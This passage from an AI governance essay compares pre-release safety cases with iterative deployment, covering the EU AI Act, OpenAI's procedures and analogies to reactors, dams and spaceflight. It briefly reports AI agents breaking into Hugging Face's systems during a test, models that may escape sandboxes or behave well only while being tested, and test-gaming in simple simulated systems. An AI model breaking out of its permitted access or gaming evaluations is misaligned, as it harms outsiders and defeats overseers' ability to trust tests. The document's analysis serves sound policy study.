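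OpenAI then judges the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If the risk is too high, the company doesn't release the model until it has added enough protection. Otherwise, it writes down why it accepts the risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. The written assumption in its safety case for the September training run was useful in the same way. OpenAI includes the results in the model report and publishes details in a system card at launch.

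After release, OpenAI updates the report on a model covered by EU law if something, such as further training or a serious incident, seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risk. For its most capable models, it decides at least every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception helps a company that replaces models quickly, but people may still be using the old model.

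The framework gives no figure for acceptable risk, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had accepted too much. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release. The procedure covers released models but only "in some cases" internal ones that might get around oversight. Many of the failures during training and testing in 2026 would therefore have fallen outside the procedure, leaving OpenAI to deal with them under its Preparedness Framework.

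### High-risk systems: who assesses them

The other part of the AI Act works more like product regulation. Before the maker of a high-risk system sells it or puts it into service, the system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the maker assesses its own system. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. American carmakers certify their own cars in much the same way.

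A maker of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces, can assess its own system if it fully follows the official technical standards. If it doesn't, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to do these assessments. AI used as a safety component in a lift or a medical device goes through the existing EU procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

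A notified body can keep a system off the market by refusing the certificate. If the maker assesses the system itself, national authorities usually step in only after release, when they can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. The assessment requirement also applies to internal use if the maker uses the system for its intended purpose. For example, an employer that builds software to rank its own job applicants must assess the software before relying on it, even if the employer never sells a copy.

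A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn in use does not need one for changes that the maker specified in advance and included in the original assessment. This is a reasonable way to regulate constantly changing software, provided the maker can predict what the system will learn.

The technical standards were late, and the EU postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

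### Testing on people before certification

Makers may need to try a system on real people before they can tell whether it meets the requirements. Article 60 of the Act lets them do this for the listed high-risk uses before the conformity assessment is complete. The maker must submit a test plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the maker can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test could therefore go ahead without anyone at an overworked authority having read the plan.

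The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The maker can extend it by up to another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must give informed consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

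Qualified people have to oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is easy if the software marks exams, because a teacher can mark them again, but much harder if it controls an electricity network, because nobody can undo a blackout. A maker could still test such software by having it recommend actions while a human operator decides whether to take them. The low-power tests at Shoreham would have failed a rule like this, because they left the plant radioactive.

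The authority can inspect without warning and suspend or end the test. The maker must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the test. The maker is also liable for any damage.

Even a well-run test may reveal little about rare errors. Suppose an employer tries hiring software on 600 applicants and finds no serious mistakes. By the 3/n rule, the software could still make a serious mistake on as many as one in every 200 applicants. Some mistakes are also hard to see, because the employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

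Article 60 does not apply to a frontier model just because it is powerful. A developer can give a new agent to its own staff, or to selected customers, without asking an authority to approve a test plan, setting an end date, or showing that someone can reverse the agent's actions.

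## Must a safety claim come before release? The arguments

American AI laws mostly require a developer to publish its reasoning about a model's risks, then let it decide whether to release the model. People who find this too lax want the developer to convince someone else before release. Others reply that nobody can find out whether a new technology is safe without using it, so demanding proof beforehand mainly prevents learning. People had the same argument about nuclear power long before language models existed.

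### The case for a claim first

Buhl and colleagues want a developer to write a safety case before each major decision, an independent reviewer to examine it, and a board or regulator to consider it when deciding. They presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so a lack of evidence counts against release.

They also insist that the case address outcomes. A developer can truthfully report that it ran the best available tests, or followed its policy, without showing that the model is safe enough. If the policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, the developer must also explain why a model below them poses an acceptable risk. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although its policy didn't require this.

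The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for the most dangerous models, as Buhl and colleagues admit. Their sketch for a current model uses an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. OpenAI can no longer argue this about hacking, since Astra met the company's Critical threshold. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are much harder to show. A strict presumption of danger might prevent a developer from ever releasing such a model, while a lax one could let it produce a long document that gives false assurance, a complaint critics make about safety cases in other industries.

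Supporters can answer that if nobody can explain why a model is safe enough, that is a good reason to wait. This argument is persuasive as long as reviewers can recognise a bad explanation. But FAA engineers reviewed Boeing's battery assessment several times without noticing how much it relied on one nail test.

Feakins and colleagues agree that the claim should come before release, but think most writers on AI ask for it too late. Those writers justify safety cases by citing their record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that one can't rely on that record without using the same methods, and engineers in those industries argue from decisions they made while building. For an AI model, such decisions might include changing the training to limit what the model learns about weapons, or considering before training whether to use a design that performs better but reasons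 in a way people can't follow. Feakins and colleagues would also consider the company's organisation and culture, which they think may matter more as models become more capable. The confusion among OpenAI's staff over whether to stop the September run supports their view.

These decisions are arguably weaker evidence in AI. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate the effect, but a developer who removes documents from the training data cannot calculate what the model will be unable to do. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on the final tests than it would for an engine. Feakins and colleagues still seem right about the timing. A developer can test a decision on small models or checkpoints, and changing the training data is much cheaper before the main run than after it.

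### The case for learning by use

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against demanding proof of safety before release. He called this demand "trial without error", because regulators would allow a trial only with a guarantee that it would do no harm. Often people can learn whether something is safe only by trying it. He also argued that the same technology can cause some harms and prevent others, so blocking it can also hurt people. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of that benefit would have been lost if California had first demanded statistical proof about deaths.

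Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers, to relying heavily on prediction. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) summarises Wildavsky's reason, which is that attempts to prevent predicted risks often leave people less able to deal with surprises. The loose plate at Fermi 1 gives this some support, because none of the safety advisers' questions had covered it.

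OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment on similar grounds. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers could then prepare only by practicing for the jump, and OpenAI took this approach when it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way people use the current system teaches developers how to make the next one safe, and society gets time to adapt.

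Both arguments need errors to stay small and somebody to notice them in time. The philosopher Robert Goodin had made this point in 1980, arguing that nuclear power failed both tests. An accident could be enormous, and leaked radiation might harm people long before anyone saw the effects. One can put the condition roughly as follows:

harm before correction = harm per person per day × people exposed × days until someone notices and stops it

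Staged release limits the number of people exposed to an error only if each stage lasts longer than the error takes to appear. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every week. It will have 2,000 users if a fault shows up after one week, but about a million if the fault takes ten weeks. OpenAI planned only a few days between releasing GPT-6 Astra to its first customers and releasing it much more widely.

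thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but thinks OpenAI is too confident that progress will stay gradual. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next, and the models that defeat it are likely to be the ones that could do most harm. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. thezvi concludes that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI can reply that it now requires a safety review before each new stage and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

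A release can also make stopping harder. As thezvi points out, ChatGPT drew a lot of money and attention to language models and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI learned from the release, but it also gained competitors and customers who gave it reasons to continue.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, society depends on it and change is difficult. Justice Douglas's fear of momentum at Fermi 1 was a version of this problem for a single plant. The problem affects both sides of the argument, because a safety claim required before release must be made when there is least evidence, but people who wait to learn from use may learn too late to act.

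Collingridge favoured small steps and flexible decisions that people could correct. A hosted AI model meets this standard fairly well, since Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Published weights and dams meet it poorly because they are hard to undo.

OpenAI has recently moved towards a mixture of the two positions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already called for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a further proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Below that level, developers could presumably go on learning by use.

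To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to each correct next word, or more precisely, each piece of a word. If that mean is one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Since developers can forecast this kind of score, a threshold based on it could require a safety claim before construction.

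But perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Release as an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing one is then, in effect, an experiment on society. He derives sixteen conditions for new technology from the principles behind medicine's rules for experiments on people: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and being just.

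Several conditions concern how people should run the experiment. Before exposing society to a technology, they should learn about it by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. They should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible and scale up deliberately, to avoid large harms and to learn more. They should also monitor the results and be able and willing to stop. At Teton, the Bureau of Reclamation failed badly at monitoring and stopping, and OpenAI was slow to stop its September training run.

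Van de Poel takes two more conditions from the writers on learning by use. Following Collingridge, he wants experimenters to keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into one technology. Following Wildavsky, he wants them to avoid experiments that undermine resilience. He also asks for a clear division of responsibility because, unlike a clinical trial, a new technology has no single investigator in charge, and companies, regulators and users may each assume someone else is watching.

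Consent is the hardest part to carry over from medicine. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed informed consent as the main test for new technology. Van de Poel objects that a reactor accident would affect everyone nearby, so requiring each person's consent would give each a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information people would need may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger allowed a representative group to consent on behalf of others, but van de Poel finds it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may still be too strict, and he doubts that a majority's agreement counts as informed consent.

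He replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies. A majority could still impose an unfair burden on a few people, so he adds protections for them. People subject to the experiment should be informed, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. The hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

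Withdrawal raises much the same problem as consent. A passenger can stop using Waymo, but a pedestrian can withdraw only by staying off the streets, and the people of Rexburg could have avoided the danger from Teton only by moving house. Where people cannot leave, justifying the risk depends more on public approval, fair distribution and compensation. California's permits for driverless cars come closer to meeting these conditions than most arrangements for AI models do, because public agencies approve each stage, whereas no public body had to approve OpenAI's training runs.

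Someone who favours learning by use could object that sixteen conditions would stop almost anything. Van de Poel answers that each condition applies unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and that people should revise the conditions as they gain experience. This flexibility makes the framework more practical, but a company can always claim to have a stronger reason, so someone else needs to judge the exceptions.

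### Passengers who consent and neighbours who cannot

American law on commercial spaceflight relies on consent. A company needs an FAA licence to launch people into space, but the FAA does not certify that the vehicle is safe for them. The company must tell each passenger this in writing, along with the known hazards, the safety record of vehicles that have carried people, and that some hazards are unknown. The passenger must have a chance to ask questions and then give written consent. Since 2004 Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board, except in response to deaths, serious injuries and dangerous near misses. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to January 2028. The ban is meant to let companies learn by flying before regulators set the rules, a purpose much like Wildavsky's.

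This partly answers van de Poel's point about missing information. Nobody can describe an undiscovered hazard, but a passenger can understand that such hazards exist and decide to go anyway.

The people below the flight path have made no such decision. The company cannot identify them all beforehand, and a passenger has no right to accept a risk for them. The FAA therefore limits the risk to the public separately. Under its 2020 licensing rules, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and no individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance per launch. In simple terms:

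expected casualties per launch = chance of an accident × average casualties on the ground per accident

A rocket can be quite unreliable and still meet the first limit if few people are in its way. Suppose a new rocket fails once in 20 launches. The company can meet that limit if each failure injures or kills an average of no more than 0.002 people on the ground, perhaps by launching over the sea or an empty desert. If every failure kills those on board, the passengers accept a risk 50,000 times the limit for an individual bystander. When Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over the Mojave Desert in October 2014, one pilot died and the other suffered serious injuries, but the wreckage hurt nobody on the ground.

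An AI company can likewise ask customers to accept some risks to themselves, but customers can't accept risks on behalf of outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to any risk when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A sandbox is the closest AI developers can get to testing in an empty desert, but a model may find a way out. No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU sets a numerical limit on the risk to outsiders comparable to the FAA's.

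### Whether the engineering comparison misleads

Some AI safety researchers think developers could learn more from organisations that guard against dishonest employees than from the makers of reactors and aircraft. Safety engineers mostly work with complicated machines whose parts they understand, and try to keep failures rare under realistic conditions. An AI system may have a central part that nobody understands well. People also look for ways around its safeguards, and the model itself may work against its developer, for example by behaving well only while it is being tested. A low failure rate in ordinary use is weaker evidence of safety for such a system, because an attacker will search for the rare case that works and then repeat it.

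Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases separate, and that applying the method to security has been difficult. This is a good reason not to apply aviation's failure rates to AI, but a weaker reason to drop the safety claim, because a developer can still explain what an attacker would have to do, show that skilled people tried and failed, and write down its assumptions.

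The critics also worry that a regulator free to decide what counts as an adequate argument may give in to political pressure. Fixed rules would be harder to bend, but they may go out of date as models and attacks change.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, argues that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case do collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's criticism applies better to cases that developers write at the end to defend a decision they have already made.

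In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticizes proposals in which a company builds an AI system, someone evaluates the finished product, and the company either releases it or does more work. This approach suits a car's brake line, which endangers the public only once the car is on the road. He argues that it fails for advanced AI because tests of a finished system do not reliably show how it will behave after release, and because the system can do serious harm before release.

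To support the first point, he cites a simulated robot that people were training to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another experiment, a researcher tested simulated organisms in isolation and removed mutants that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop reproducing during it. Both systems were far simpler than a modern language model, so defeating a test does not take much intelligence.

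The Hugging Face break-in supports his second point, since it happened during a test. But this is an argument against relying on a single check at the end, and Korzekwa accepts that such checks may help alongside other rules. The comparison with reactors and dams still holds, because a reactor can harm its neighbours during start-up, and the Teton Dam's collapse killed people during its first filling. Nuclear regulators require a safety claim before construction partly for this reason.

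The problem of unreliable tests is harder to answer because it also weakens the case for staged release. A model that behaves well with a few trusted customers may behave differently when it has more tools or more to gain. Monitoring at each stage helps only if the monitors can recognise the change in behaviour.

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, David Janků calls tests before release necessary but insufficient. He wants policymakers to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development. He warns that models can be stolen and that a model that passed its tests can become dangerous later. He cites researchers who showed that a little extra training, costing as little as $200, could remove a model's safeguards.

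Collingridge's dilemma also applies to this proposal. Before training, a developer knows too little to guarantee much about a very capable model, so the requirement could amount to a ban. Janků would accept a ban on some systems. For others, a provisional finding like the AEC's at Fermi 1 would be more realistic, as long as the authority was prepared to refuse permission later.

### Facts, and who may impose risk

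Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can study whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually, how soon people notice errors, and how well tests predict behaviour after release. For example, OpenAI replayed old conversations and correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour among its GPT-5 models. That is some evidence that developers can learn about ordinary faults from one model to the next, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of rare catastrophes. Whether safety cases make systems safer is also a factual question. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but direct evidence is hard to collect.

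Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a release would bring a benefit B to the developer and its customers, with a chance p of causing harm H to other people. Someone who simply adds up gains and losses would favour release if:

B > p × H

Each of the three figures is open to dispute, but someone who accepted them all could still object that the people who might be harmed would not receive the benefit and never agreed to the exchange. Wildavsky gives most weight to the overall effect on safety. Van de Poel's conditions on approval, fairness and compensation limit what one group may do to another to improve overall safety.

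Disagreement over the burden of proof is partly factual, about how often new models turn out to be dangerous, and partly moral, about who should bear the consequences of not knowing. Requiring the developer to show that a model is safe makes customers wait for its benefits while the developer collects evidence. If outsiders must instead show that it is dangerous, they bear the risk in the meantime, usually with much less information than the developer has.

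A developer in California can currently accept a risk on behalf of people who have never used its model, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of these decisions do not belong to developers. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that the decision to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".
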